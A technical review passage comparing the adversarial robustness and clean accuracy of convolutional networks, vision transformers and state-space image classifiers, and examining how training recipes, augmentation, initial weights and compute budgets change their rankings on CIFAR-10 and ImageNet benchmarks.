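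The ten models with the highest AutoAttack accuracy on each leaderboard also have lower clean accuracy than the best ordinary model. The gap is 5.9 points on CIFAR-10 under the l-infinity norm, 5.7 on CIFAR-10 under l2, 21.2 on CIFAR-100 and 13.1 on ImageNet. The largest gap for any CIFAR-10 model is 54.8 points, for a five-layer network with 44.7% clean accuracy, whose developers trained it so that they could prove its robustness mathematically. The clean accuracy of robust models has improved over time, with the ImageNet average rising from 62.6% for models published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024.

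Bunzel's architecture-matched figures are imprecise because 94 of the 184 matched models are paired with a proxy rather than the same architecture. For the WRN-70-16, which is common on the CIFAR leaderboards, he uses the WRN-40-8, which is shallower and half as wide.

This proxy seems to have introduced an error on CIFAR-100. Bunzel gives a gap of 20.21 points for a WRN-70-16 with 75.13% clean accuracy, which implies a reference accuracy of 95.34%. He lists that accuracy for the WRN-40-8 on CIFAR-10, and it is almost 15 points above the 80.75% he lists for the WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-100. The largest matched gap on this leaderboard, 34.48 points, implies the same reference, since RobustBench lists a WRN-70-16 with 60.86% clean accuracy. Six of the CIFAR-100 entries use a WRN-70-16 on its own. If Bunzel compared all six with 95.34%, using 80.75% instead would reduce the average gap from 17.5 points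 to about 15.2.

The direct matches avoid this error, so they are the better figures to use. They show an average loss of clean accuracy of 4 to 14 points, depending on the leaderboard, though two of the four averages are based on ten models or fewer. Their largest gap on CIFAR-100 is 21.52 points, between a WRN-28-10 with 59.23% clean accuracy and the correct reference of 80.75%. Bunzel counts all 30 ImageNet models as direct matches, which is generous because RobustBench's ImageNet models include several with an added convolutional stem and one that combines two networks.

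The accuracy of the reference models also depends on their training recipes. For the WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10, Bunzel uses a published accuracy of 96.0%, whereas RobustBench's own ordinarily trained version has 94.8%. For some ImageNet architectures, he deliberately uses models trained with the original recipe rather than a later, improved one. This choice can make the loss of clean accuracy look noticeably smaller for older designs, since a modern recipe raised the ResNet-50's accuracy by 2.7 points in experiments by Liu and colleagues.

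Several of Bunzel's figure captions contradict his results. In one, he writes that no robust CIFAR-10 model exceeds 64% clean accuracy, although their average in his table is 87.5%. Another caption gives 64% as the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the text gives 75.28%. The tables are more reliable, except for the CIFAR-100 proxies.

Each robust model has its own training recipe, so even correct gaps in clean accuracy would not show which architecture loses least under adversarial training. For example, the WRN-28-10 models with more than 50% robust accuracy have clean accuracies 2.3 to 9.5 points below Bunzel's reference of 96.0%.

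### A vision transformer against a WideResNet

WideResNets held the top places on CIFAR-10 for years, and many researchers doubted that vision transformers could compete on such a small dataset. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* that transformers just need more data. They trained a ViT-L/2, a large vision transformer that cuts each image into 2×2-pixel patches, on a mixture of real and synthetic images. RobustBench does not list the model, but the model's published scores can be compared with those of the two leading entries.

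| Model | Clean | Robust, AutoAttack | Robust, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/2 | 95.76% | 74.97% | not listed |
| WRN-94-16 with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| WRN-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |

In the first two rows, the transformer's clean accuracy is 2.2 points higher than the modified WideResNet's, but its robust accuracy under AutoAttack is 0.3 points lower, a difference of 31 of the 10,000 test images.

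The flip depends on an attack that overestimated one model's robustness. *MeanSparse* (2024) describes an operator that researchers add to a network after adversarial training. It suppresses small variations of the network's internal features around their averages, which should weaken an attack while barely affecting clean accuracy. However, suppressing these variations can also deprive an attack of useful gradients. RobustBench's lower figure comes from an attack that handles this problem by computing the network's output with the real operator and the gradients with a smoother substitute.

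This stronger attack reduced the robust accuracy of the modified WRN-94-16 from 75.28% to 73.10%, below the unmodified network's 73.71%. Two other modified networks also fell below their unmodified versions. On CIFAR-10, the operator appeared to improve a variant of the WRN-70-16 from 71.07% to 72.08%, but the stronger attack reduced it to 68.94%. On CIFAR-100, the operator appeared to improve a WRN-70-16 from 42.67% to 44.78%, but the same attack reduced it to 42.25%.

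With the corrected figure, the ViT-L/2 dominates both versions of the WRN-94-16. Wu, Song and colleagues take their result as strong evidence that the transformer is the better architecture, since it used less and poorer synthetic data than the WRN-94-16. The models differ in several other ways, however:

- Synthetic data: the ViT-L/2 used 50 million generated images, and the WRN-94-16 used 300 million of higher measured quality.
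- Size: the ViT-L/2 has 302 million parameters, fewer than the WRN-94-16.
- Optimiser: Wu, Song and colleagues used one called Lion, because their transformers trained badly with stochastic gradient descent, the usual choice for WideResNets.
- Loss: they set the robustness weight to 3, after comparing five values on a smaller transformer. Earlier work had found 5 best for the robust accuracy of WideResNets.
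- Label smoothing, which shifts part of the target probability from the correct class to the others: they used 0.4, against 0.1 in an established WideResNet recipe.
- Changes after training: only the modified WRN-94-16 has the MeanSparse operator.

Both networks trained for about 10,000 epochs. After 2,000 epochs, the ViT-L/2 had 94.8% clean and 72.2% robust accuracy, which put it ahead of the unmodified WRN-94-16 on clean accuracy but behind it on robust accuracy. The additional epochs put it ahead on both.

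Wu, Song and colleagues also provide a closer comparison. They trained ViT-B/2, a smaller transformer with 85 million parameters, for 2,000 epochs with the same 50 million synthetic images that earlier researchers had used for WRN-70-16, a WideResNet with 267 million parameters. The transformer had 94.4% clean and 71.3% robust accuracy, compared with 93.3% and 70.7% for the WideResNet, but the loss settings still differed. With a robustness weight of 5 and label smoothing of 0.1, ViT-B/2 had 93.0% clean and 71.1% robust accuracy, so it kept a small lead in robust accuracy but lost its lead in clean accuracy.

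A comparison can be unfair even when every setting is matched. A ViT-B/2 reached only 75.1% clean accuracy with stochastic gradient descent, compared with 94.4% with Lion, while a WRN-28-10 did almost equally well with both optimisers.

All but three of RobustBench's 98 robust CIFAR-10 models are dominated by another entry on clean accuracy and best known robust accuracy. The three are the WRN-94-16 and the two combinations of a robust and an ordinary network, which have 95.2% clean accuracy but at most 69.7% robust accuracy. The ViT-L/2's published scores are higher than those of all three on both metrics. If its robust accuracy holds up under stronger attacks, this one model shows that a transformer can reach this combination of clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Finding out how much of the result comes from attention would require comparing the ViT-L/2 with a WideResNet trained on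 the same data and tuned as carefully.

### Stating that recipes differ

Authors can make a mixed table much easier to interpret by describing how the recipes differ. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, do this in a few lines. Their subject is whether robust networks classify ambiguous images as people do, and they needed four strong ImageNet models for the purpose. They report these accuracies on 1,000 test images:

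| Model | Clean | Robust, AutoAttack | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 62.3% | 197 million parameters |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 60.1% | 198 million parameters |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 49.7% | 87 million parameters |
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 42.2% | 45 million parameters |

The four models rank in the same order on clean and robust accuracy, with the ResNet-101 last, but the ranking doesn't establish that the ResNet is the weakest design. Reznik and colleagues state that the training recipes differed. They trained all four models against a three-step attack with a limit of 4/255, but the ResNet-101 had a shorter schedule with stochastic gradient descent, while the other three had 300 epochs with AdamW and stronger augmentation. The ResNet is also the smallest of the four. Its 20-point deficit to the Swin-L on robust accuracy therefore reflects size and training as well as architecture,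 and the table doesn't show how much each contributes.

ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L are a much better pair to compare, since they are almost the same size and had similar training. Swin-L leads by 0.9 points on clean accuracy and 2.2 on robust accuracy, or 9 and 22 images out of 1,000. In Croce and colleagues' ImageNet table, its leads are 0.9 and 1.1 points, so about half of the robust lead may be due to the choice of test images.

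## Convolutional networks and transformers trained alike

In 2021, soon after the vision transformer appeared, several groups compared its robustness with that of convolutional networks and reached different conclusions. Shao and colleagues reported that transformers resisted attacks better and that convolutions could make a model less robust, while Mahmood and colleagues found transformers just as vulnerable to an attacker with full access to the model.

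In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) objected that claims that transformers were more robust rested on unequal comparisons. A typical comparison was between a ResNet-50, with about 25 million parameters, and a ViT-B, with about 86 million. The models also differed in training data, number of epochs and augmentation, and the earlier papers did little to measure the effects of these differences.

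### ResNet-50 against DeiT-S

For their own comparison, Bai and colleagues chose ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, a small transformer of similar size (about 22 million parameters). They trained both on ImageNet for 100 epochs, a third of DeiT's usual schedule. The ResNet-50 used stochastic gradient descent and almost no regularisation. DeiT-S used AdamW, an optimiser that adapts the step size to each parameter, and three strong kinds of augmentation: random distortions (RandAugment), blends of two images (Mixup) and patches pasted from one image into another (CutMix).

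After ordinary training, the ResNet-50 had 76.9% clean accuracy and DeiT-S had 76.8%. Under AutoAttack with a perturbation limit of 0.001, about a quarter of one colour level, DeiT-S was more robust, with 22.1% accuracy compared with 17.8% for the ResNet-50. At the standard limit of 4/255, the accuracy of both models fell to zero.

Bai and colleagues then trained both models adversarially at 4/255, with a single attack step per image to save computation. This worked for the ResNet-50, but DeiT-S collapsed to about 4% robust accuracy under PGD-5. They argue that images distorted and blended by data augmentation became too hard to learn once the attack had altered them too. When they increased the augmentation gradually over the first ten epochs, DeiT-S reached about 44%.

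They also swapped the training recipes. With the ResNet's optimiser, schedule and light augmentation, DeiT-S trained stably, but its clean accuracy fell by 6.6 points to 59.9% and its robust accuracy under PGD-100 fell by 8.4 points to 31.9%. The ResNet-50's training collapsed with AdamW and became unstable with strong augmentation.

Switching to the transformer's activation function did help the ResNet-50. An activation function is a simple non-linear function that a network applies to its internal values between layers. ResNets normally use ReLU, which turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Transformers normally use GELU, a smooth curve of similar shape. Earlier research had suggested that ReLU's abrupt change of slope weakens adversarial training.

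| Model | Activation | Clean | PGD-5 | PGD-100 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.77% | 38.70% | 32.26% | 26.41% |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.38% | 44.01% | 40.27% | 35.51% |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.50% | 43.95% | 40.32% | 35.50% |

With ReLU, the ResNet-50 leads DeiT-S by 0.3 points on clean accuracy but trails it by 9.1 points under AutoAttack. Switching to GELU removes this ranking flip, mostly by raising the ResNet-50's survival share from 39.6% to 52.7%. The ResNet-50 then leads by 0.01 points under AutoAttack, or five of the 50,000 test images, so the two models are effectively tied on robust accuracy.

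A weaker test would have made the problem with ReLU look smaller, since the ReLU network trails DeiT-S by only 5.3 points under PGD-5.

Bai and colleagues found a similar effect of training under a different kind of attack, in which the attacker covers up to a tenth of the image with textured patches. Among ordinarily trained models, DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and the ResNet-50 only 19.7%, but only DeiT-S had been trained with CutMix and RandAugment. Adding CutMix to the ResNet-50's training raised its accuracy under attack to 49.1%, above that of DeiT-S, and adding both raised it to 52.4%, with almost no change in clean accuracy.

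The adversarially trained models in the table match in size, epochs, training attack and, in the last two rows, activation function, but they differ in optimiser, learning-rate schedule and augmentation. The experiment therefore shows that a convolutional network can be as robust as a transformer of the same size when each has a training recipe that suits it, but not that the two designs perform equally under the same recipe.

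### Is an activation function part of the architecture?

Bai and colleagues count GELU among the transformer's "training recipes", but it better fits the usual definition of architecture because it is part of what each layer computes and remains in the network after training. An optimiser or augmentation method affects only the parameters that training produces.

The conclusion depends on whether GELU counts as part of the training recipe or the architecture. If it is part of the recipe, the ResNet-50 caught up with DeiT-S through better training, but if it is part of the architecture, the standard ResNet-50 is the less robust design by nine points and the GELU version is a different, better design. A results table that lists a model only as "ResNet-50" can hide a difference of that size.

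On either reading, closing the gap did not require attention, because the modified ResNet-50 has none. The table has no DeiT-S with ReLU, so the comparison does not show how much DeiT-S depends on GELU.

### Forty-nine architectures under one recipe

Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) applied equal training much more widely in *Robust ART*. Their benchmark, RobustART, covers 49 published ImageNet architectures from 15 families, including convolutional networks, transformers and MLP-Mixers, which use neither convolution nor attention. They trained all the models for 100 epochs with the same type of learning-rate schedule and the same light augmentation, but not the same optimiser. Convolutional networks used stochastic gradient descent, and the others used AdamW because they can fail to train without it.

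The five best models on clean images and under AutoAttack were:

| Rank | Clean images | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ResNeXt-101 | ViTAE-S |
| 2 | WideResNet-101 | ViT-B/32 |
| 3 | RegNetX-6400M | DeiT-B |
| 4 | ResNet-152 | ViT-B/16 |
| 5 | Swin-B | ViTAE-T |

The top four models on the clean-image list are convolutional networks, while all five on the AutoAttack list are transformers. No model appears on both lists. Tang and colleagues conclude that transformers resist adversarial attacks better than convolutional networks of comparable size when both are trained alike.

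That conclusion applies to ordinarily trained models, which resist only tiny perturbations. Under the worst case of several attacks, the ViT-B/16 scored 22.3% at the smallest budget (0.5/255 in the l-infinity norm) and 0.06% at the middle budget (2/255). The ranking of architectures can also change between these budgets. Under PGD, DeiT models beat ResNeXt models at 0.5/255 but lost to them at 2/255.

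The measure of robustness also favours transformers. Tang and colleagues score a model by one minus the attack's success rate, which is apparently not the same as robust accuracy. One of their ViT-B/16 models has 74.7% clean accuracy but scores 75.8% on the worst-case measure, and robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. The score is probably the share of initially correct predictions that stay correct under attack. Under the common recipe, the ViT-B/16 had 66.7% clean accuracy and the ResNet-50 had 76.3%, so the transformer's share would have to be about 14% higher, in relative terms, for the two models to have equal robust accuracy.

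Tang and colleagues also trained some architectures adversarially. Clean accuracy fell from 76.3% to 57.8% for the ResNet-50, but only from 66.6% to 60.1% for the ViT-B/16, so the transformer moved from almost ten points behind to two points ahead. They infer that adversarial training suits transformers better.

There are two reasons to doubt this inference. The ViT-B/16 is more than three times as large as the ResNet-50, the mismatch that Bai and colleagues had criticised. The ViT's loss of clean accuracy also looks small partly because the common recipe gave it a low starting accuracy. Tang and colleagues' ordinarily trained ViT-B/16 reached 75.1% with the stronger augmentation that transformers usually receive. From that baseline, the loss is 15 points instead of 6.5, much closer to the ResNet-50's 18.5.

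### ConvNeXt, Swin and ViT after adversarial training

*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023; a preprint since published in a journal) provides a larger set of adversarially trained models. Reznik and colleagues took their four networks from its benchmark, ARES-Bench, re-tested them on the same images, and confirmed their clean, PGD-100 and AutoAttack accuracies.

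All the networks were trained against the same attack. ConvNeXt, ViT and Swin also shared one 300-epoch recipe, but the ResNets were trained for 95 epochs with a different optimiser, because parts of the newer recipe did not suit them. The accuracies below were measured on 1,000 test images.

| Model | Clean | PGD-100 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 67.0% | 38.7% | 34.1% |
| ViT-S | 70.7% | 47.5% | 43.7% |
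| ResNet-152 | 72.4% | 49.6% | 46.7% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 77.3% | 56.9% | 54.3% |
| Swin-S | 76.6% | 58.4% | 55.6% |
| ViT-B | 74.7% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 77.2% | 59.0% | 56.8% |
| Swin-B | 76.6% | 60.2% | 57.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 61.7% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 63.9% | 62.3% |

In their introduction, Liu, Dong and colleagues report more than 60% robustness for Swin at 4/255 but don't name the attack. In the table, Swin-L reaches 62.3% under AutoAttack, while Swin-B exceeds 60% only under the weaker PGD-100. The result also depends on the choice of test images, since the same Swin-L scores 59.6% on the different selection used by RobustBench. Bunzel lists a Swin-L with 62.1%, but that version contains the MeanSparse operator, which inflated AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10.

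The three B models are the best matched because they have nearly the same number of parameters and the same training recipe. ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network, beats ViT-B, a transformer, by 2.5 points on clean accuracy and 7.1 under AutoAttack. Swin-B, also a transformer, beats ConvNeXt-B by half a point under AutoAttack. The choice between the two transformers therefore matters far more in this comparison than the choice between ConvNeXt and Swin.

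At sizes S and B, ConvNeXt has higher clean accuracy and Swin has higher robust accuracy, but the gaps are 5 to 13 images out of 1,000. Liu, Dong and colleagues also measured clean accuracy on the full set of 50,000 images, where ConvNeXt's lead shrinks to 0.3 points at both sizes. At size L, Swin leads on both metrics.

Under AutoAttack, ViT-S is 9.6 points more accurate than the similarly sized ResNet-50. This is close to the gap Bai and colleagues found before they replaced ReLU. But ViT-S trained for three times as many epochs, so the table cannot show how much of its lead comes from attention.

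Liu, Dong and colleagues offer two explanations of their results that are hard to reconcile. They attribute Swin's success mainly to its hierarchical design with self-attention. Elsewhere they argue that attention matters less than other features modern networks share, such as cutting the input into patches, larger filters and fewer activation and normalisation layers. ConvNeXt's results support the view that attention is unnecessary. They are weaker evidence that those particular features matter, because the older convolutional networks that lack them were also trained with a different recipe.

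The results also reverse part of the order in RobustART. Tang and colleagues found Swin less resistant to attack than ViT after ordinary training, and Liu, Dong and colleagues also found ViT the most resistant of their ordinarily trained models. After adversarial training, Swin-B leads ViT-B by 7.6 points. The ranking of architectures after ordinary training is therefore a poor guide to their ranking after adversarial training.

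### One recipe for all or the best recipe for each

Tang and colleagues argue for training architectures with the same recipe because training techniques affect them differently. AdamW, for example, usually made ordinary ResNets less robust than stochastic gradient descent did. But for MobileNetV3, a small convolutional network designed for phones, it raised clean accuracy from 69.2% to 73.6% and robustness under PGD from 11.4% to 21.6%. If only one architecture is trained with a helpful technique, the technique's effect will look like an effect of the architecture.

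The same evidence can count against a common training recipe, since any single optimiser will favour some architectures. Liu, Dong and colleagues make a related criticism of RobustART, arguing that its aligned settings produce models that perform well below the best their architectures can achieve.

The table below rearranges the results of Bai and colleagues according to four possible rules for a fair comparison, to show how much the outcome depends on the rule chosen. Robust accuracy is measured under PGD-100.

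| Rule | ResNet-50: clean | ResNet-50: robust | DeiT-S: clean | DeiT-S: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet recipe for both | 66.8% | 32.3% | 59.9% | 31.9% |
| Own recipe for each | 66.8% | 32.3% | 66.5% | 40.3% |
| Own recipe for each, GELU in both | 67.4% | 40.3% | 66.5% | 40.3% |
| AdamW for both | collapsed | collapsed | 66.5% | 40.3% |

When both models are trained with the ResNet recipe, ResNet-50 beats DeiT-S on both clean accuracy and adversarial robustness. When each model uses its own recipe, the one with higher clean accuracy is less robust, but this reversal disappears if both use GELU. When both are trained with AdamW, DeiT-S wins because ResNet-50 fails to train. A researcher could defend any one of these setups as fair and, by reporting only that one, reach almost any conclusion about the two architectures.

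Training all networks with a common recipe isolates the effect of architecture, but only for that recipe. The effect may differ under another recipe, as it does here. The requirement of a common recipe is also less strict in practice than it seems. Even Tang and colleagues made an exception for the optimiser, because requiring the same one would have excluded the transformers.

Giving each architecture its best recipe is closer to what a user wants to know, which is how well a network performs after competent training. But nobody knows when a recipe is the best one. DeiT-S reached only 4% until Bai and colleagues phased in the augmentation, and the ResNet-50 looked nine points worse until they changed its activation function. A researcher who stopped after the first fix would have reported a clear win for the transformer, so such results partly depend on how much work went into each model.

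The dispute matters less for architectures that train well under the same recipe. ConvNeXt and Swin both do, and in ARES-Bench they score within about two points of each other on both metrics at every size. For pairs that need different training, such as a ResNet and a ViT, it is more informative to test both under several recipes and see whether their ranking holds, as Singh and colleagues later did with ConvNeXt and ViT.

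### Newer comparisons and state-space models

Some recent studies match part of the training across architectures. In 2025, Wu, Song and colleagues trained a ViT-B/2 and a WRN-70-16 on the same synthetic images but with different loss settings. *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, also from 2025, compares convolutional, attention and hybrid networks after adversarial fine-tuning, which starts from networks already trained on other images. Zhang, Ding and colleagues reviewed earlier comparisons in 2026, including that of Bai and colleagues, and still described the research as largely empirical, with no analysis of what attention does during adversarial training.

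Researchers have also begun to test vision state-space models, a newer family that uses neither convolution nor attention as its main operation. Such a model reads the patches of an image as a sequence and keeps a running summary h of what it has read:

$$h_t=\bar{A}h_{t-1}+\bar{B}x_t,\qquad y_t=Ch_t$$

Here x is the current patch, y is the output, and the matrices A, B and C determine what the model keeps, adds and passes on. In recent versions, these matrices vary with the input. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of patches, whereas for full attention it grows with the square of that number. VMamba, a well-known example, scans each image in four directions, and MambaVision combines this approach with transformer layers.

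Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models*, compared both with ConvNeXt, Swin and ViT. After ordinary training, the models had the following accuracies under a single-step attack at 8/255:

| Size | VMamba | MambaVision | ConvNeXt | Swin | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 42.9% | 46.2% | 36.4% | 28.9% | 2.3% |
| Small | 48.4% | 53.4% | 49.1% | 48.0% | 11.0% |
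| Base | 51.2% | 52.7% | 51.3% | 54.8% | 24.2% |

VMamba leads Swin by 14 points at the smallest size, but the lead almost vanishes at the next size, and Swin leads at the largest. *Understanding Robustness of Visual State Space Models for Image Classification* (2024) similarly finds that VMamba is more robust than transformers but gains little from added size.

These high figures mostly reflect a weak attack. When Malik and colleagues used 20 steps at the same limit, almost every model fell to nearly zero. Under PGD with a limit of only 1/255, VMamba-B kept 33.1%, while ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B and Swin-B kept between 30.1% and 31.0%. So among base-size models, ViT's large deficit in the table nearly disappears when the attack is better and the limit is smaller. Tang and colleagues had also found that ViT was less robust than ResNet under a single-step attack but more robust under AutoAttack.

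In the more relevant experiment, Malik and colleagues took tiny versions of VMamba, Swin and ViT that had been trained normally on ImageNet and adversarially fine-tuned them with TRADES, using several robustness weights and a perturbation limit of 8/255. They did this on CIFAR-10 and on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with larger images than CIFAR-10's. On Imagenette, VMamba had the highest clean and robust accuracy, Swin followed closely and ViT was the least robust. On CIFAR-10, ViT outperformed VMamba.

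The shared loss and range of weights make this comparison fairer than most, but it used only one attack, PGD-100, and did not include ConvNeXt. The models also started with different clean accuracies on ImageNet, at 82.3% for VMamba, 80.9% for Swin and 75.4% for ViT. ViT's lower starting accuracy could help explain its poor result on Imagenette, but not its success on CIFAR-10. Malik and colleagues point instead to the small size of CIFAR-10 images, which gives a state-space model far fewer patches to process.

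## Changing the recipe: initialisation, augmentation, epochs and attack steps

In 2023, Singh and colleagues trained six ImageNet networks under four recipes, each changing one part of the previous recipe. The ranking of two of these networks changed almost every time.

### Two networks under four recipes

The two models are ConvNeXt-T and ViT-S, both with a convolutional stem. ConvNeXt-T has about a quarter more parameters, but ViT-S needs slightly more computation per image. Every run used adversarial training with two steps of APGD, instead of plain PGD, at a perturbation limit of 4/255. The first three recipes lasted 50 epochs. Robust accuracy is measured with AutoAttack on 5,000 images.

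| Recipe | ConvNeXt-T: clean | ConvNeXt-T: robust | ViT-S: clean | ViT-S: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random initial weights, random crops only | 64.2% | 37.6% | 62.8% | 34.4% |
| Initial weights from ordinary training | 69.1% | 42.2% | 71.2% | 44.3% |
| The same, with heavy augmentation | 69.1% | 47.5% | 69.9% | 44.0% |
| The same, for 300 epochs | 72.7% | 49.5% | 72.5% | 48.1% |

From random initial weights, ConvNeXt-T leads on both clean and robust accuracy. Starting from ordinarily trained weights puts ViT-S ahead by 2.1 points on each. Adding heavy augmentation produces a ranking flip, in which ViT-S keeps a small lead on clean accuracy but falls 3.5 points behind on robust accuracy. Extending training to 300 epochs puts ConvNeXt-T ahead on both again, though by only eight images on clean accuracy. A paper that used only one of these recipes could therefore have named either architecture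 as the better one.

The flip occurred because heavy augmentation raised the share of ConvNeXt-T's correct predictions that survive the attack from 61% to 69%, while its clean accuracy stayed at 69.1%. For ViT-S, the share rose only from 62% to 63%. Singh and colleagues explain that heavy augmentation makes the task harder, so networks like ViT need longer training to benefit from it. Consistent with this explanation, extending training to 300 epochs raised robust accuracy by 4.1 points for ViT-S and 2.0 points for ConvNeXt-T.

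With the usual patch stems, however, ConvNeXt-T had higher clean and robust accuracy than ViT-S under all four recipes. Its lead varied with the recipe, ranging from 2.5 to 7.3 points.

The other two networks are versions of an isotropic ConvNeXt, which has ViT's layout but uses convolutions in place of attention. Across all six networks, the Kendall correlation between clean and robust accuracy is 1 under the first recipe, 0.6 under the second and third, and 0.73 under the fourth. The first recipe, which takes little compute, also predicts the final robust ranking well. Its correlation with the ranking after 300 epochs is 0.87, compared with 0.47 for the second recipe, so a recipe that gives higher accuracies does not necessarily give a more reliable ranking.

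### Initial weights and augmentation

A network that starts adversarial training from random weights has to learn to classify images and to resist attacks at the same time. Ordinary training beforehand teaches it to classify first. In experiments by Singh and colleagues, this pre-training raised robust accuracy by 4.6 points for ConvNeXt-T and 9.9 points for ViT-S, using only ImageNet images. Starting from weights pre-trained on the much larger ImageNet-21k dataset made almost no further difference.

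*When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (Mo, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reached similar conclusions on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. Trained from random weights, its ViT-B reached only about 30% robust accuracy even on its CIFAR-10 training images. Starting from ImageNet weights raised the robust accuracy of vision transformers under AutoAttack by about 16 points on average. Part of that gain may come from extra data, because ImageNet has over a million images and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 for training.

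Gradient clipping, a less visible setting that limits the size of the gradient the optimiser uses for each update, can matter even more. In Mo and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10 with clipping, ViT-B had 85.5% clean and 48.3% robust accuracy, ahead of Swin-B's 83.8% and 45.3%. Without clipping, Swin-B came out ahead, because it lost only 0.4 points of robust accuracy while ViT-B fell to 10% on both measures, the accuracy of guessing.

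Researchers have disagreed most about augmentation. Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022), in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, started from the usual transformer recipe, which combines MixUp, CutMix, RandAugment and Random Erasing (blanking out a random rectangle). With this recipe, the transformer XCiT-S12 had 71.7% clean and 28.7% robust accuracy on ImageNet. They then made three changes in turn:

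- Increasing the attack size gradually over the first ten epochs added 0.7 points of robust accuracy.
- Replacing the heavy augmentation with crops, flips and small colour changes added 9.4.
- Increasing the weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, added 3.0.

The result was 72.3% clean accuracy and 41.8% robust accuracy. Both recipes were also tried on three other architectures, including PoolFormer, which replaces attention with averaging of neighbouring patches.

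| Architecture | Heavy recipe: clean | Heavy recipe: robust | Light recipe: clean | Light recipe: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoolFormer-M12 | 65.9% | 34.1% | 66.2% | 34.7% |
| DeiT-S | 66.3% | 32.7% | 66.8% | 37.9% |
| XCiT-S12 | 71.7% | 28.7% | 72.3% | 41.8% |
| ConvNeXt-T | collapsed | collapsed | 71.6% | 44.4% |

Switching from the heavy recipe to the light one exactly reverses the ranking on robust accuracy. ConvNeXt-T's collapse accounts for some of this, but the other three networks also reverse their order, while keeping the same order on clean accuracy. Their clean and robust rankings are opposite under the heavy recipe and identical under the light one. A researcher with only the heavy-recipe results might have concluded that accuracy and robustness conflict across architectures. The recipes differ slightly between networks, since PoolFormer kept the lower weight decay after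 its training collapsed with the higher one.

Debenedetti and his co-authors advised against heavy augmentation in adversarial training, yet Singh and colleagues obtained their best ConvNeXt results with it. The initial weights explain much of the disagreement. Singh and colleagues also failed to train a ConvNeXt with heavy augmentation from random weights, succeeding only when they started from an ordinarily trained network. With that start, ConvNeXt-T with a convolutional stem had 42.2% robust accuracy with random crops, 45.3% with the light recipe's augmentation and 47.5% with heavy augmentation. The choice of augmentation made little difference for ViT-S, which had 44.3%, 43.6% and 44.0% respectively.

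The kind of augmentation matters too. Mo and colleagues, who also started from ordinarily trained weights, found that CutMix and MixUp made ViT-B more robust on CIFAR-10, while RandAugment made it less robust. Bai and colleagues had instead avoided a collapse by phasing in heavy augmentation. Whether an architecture "needs" light augmentation therefore depends partly on how its training begins.

### What an equal budget means

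Every attack step requires a pass through the network and back to compute gradients, and updating the parameters requires one more. The cost of training therefore grows roughly in proportion to

$$\text{passes per image} = \text{epochs}\times(\text{attack steps}+1)$$

Fifty epochs with two attack steps come to 150 passes. So do 75 epochs with one step, or 37.5 epochs with three.

Singh and colleagues use this count to show that their gains did not come from more computation. Debenedetti and his co-authors had trained ConvNeXt-T for 110 epochs with one attack step, which takes 220 passes, and reached 44.4% robust accuracy. Singh and colleagues reached 46.5% with 150 passes, and 46.4% with only 100 after adding a convolutional stem. However, the count leaves out the ordinary training that produced their initial weights. For the version with the convolutional stem, they started from published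 weights and ran 100 epochs of ordinary training, which add another 100 passes. Even without counting the training behind the published weights, the total is then 200 passes, close to the 220 that Debenedetti and his co-authors used.

The formula is approximate in other ways too. It implies that training with ten attack steps takes eleven times as much compute as ordinary training, but Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) put the figure at about nine in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. The TRADES loss also needs an extra forward pass. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* that, for a WRN-28-10, this pass multiplies the compute by 1.3 with one attack step but by only 1.08 with ten.

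Equal epochs and equal computation are two ways to match training budgets, and each favours different networks. With equal epochs, every network makes the same number of passes over the data, but a network that needs more computation per image uses more in total. Equal computation corrects for this by giving more epochs to the network that needs less computation per image. The two rules give nearly the same budgets for ConvNeXt-T and ViT-S, since 300 epochs of ConvNeXt-T take about as much computation as 276 of ViT-S. They differ greatly for a WRN-28-10 and a WRN-70-16, because the larger network needs about 7.4 times as much computation per image.

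Under the third rule, researchers train each network until it stops improving. This avoids penalising networks that learn slowly and is probably the fairest test of what an architecture can do, but it gives little information about how efficiently the architecture uses training compute. Even 300 epochs may not be enough. ViT-S gained twice as much as ConvNeXt-T when training was extended to 300 epochs, so further training might have closed more of the gap.

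### A third attack step

For base-size networks, the gaps between architectures are about as small as the effects of a modest change in the recipe. The table below shows seven results from Singh and colleagues' comparison of large models. The last two rows are ARES-Bench networks, which Singh and colleagues tested on the same 5,000 images as their own networks.

| Model | Epochs | Attack steps | Passes per image | Clean | Robust |
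|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, convolutional stem | 50 | 2 | 150 | 74.38% | 52.58% |
| ConvNeXt-B, convolutional stem | 50 | 2 | 150 | 75.32% | 54.38% |
| ViT-B, convolutional stem | 250 | 2 | 750 | 76.30% | 54.66% |
| ConvNeXt-B, convolutional stem | 250 | 2 | 750 | 75.90% | 56.14% |
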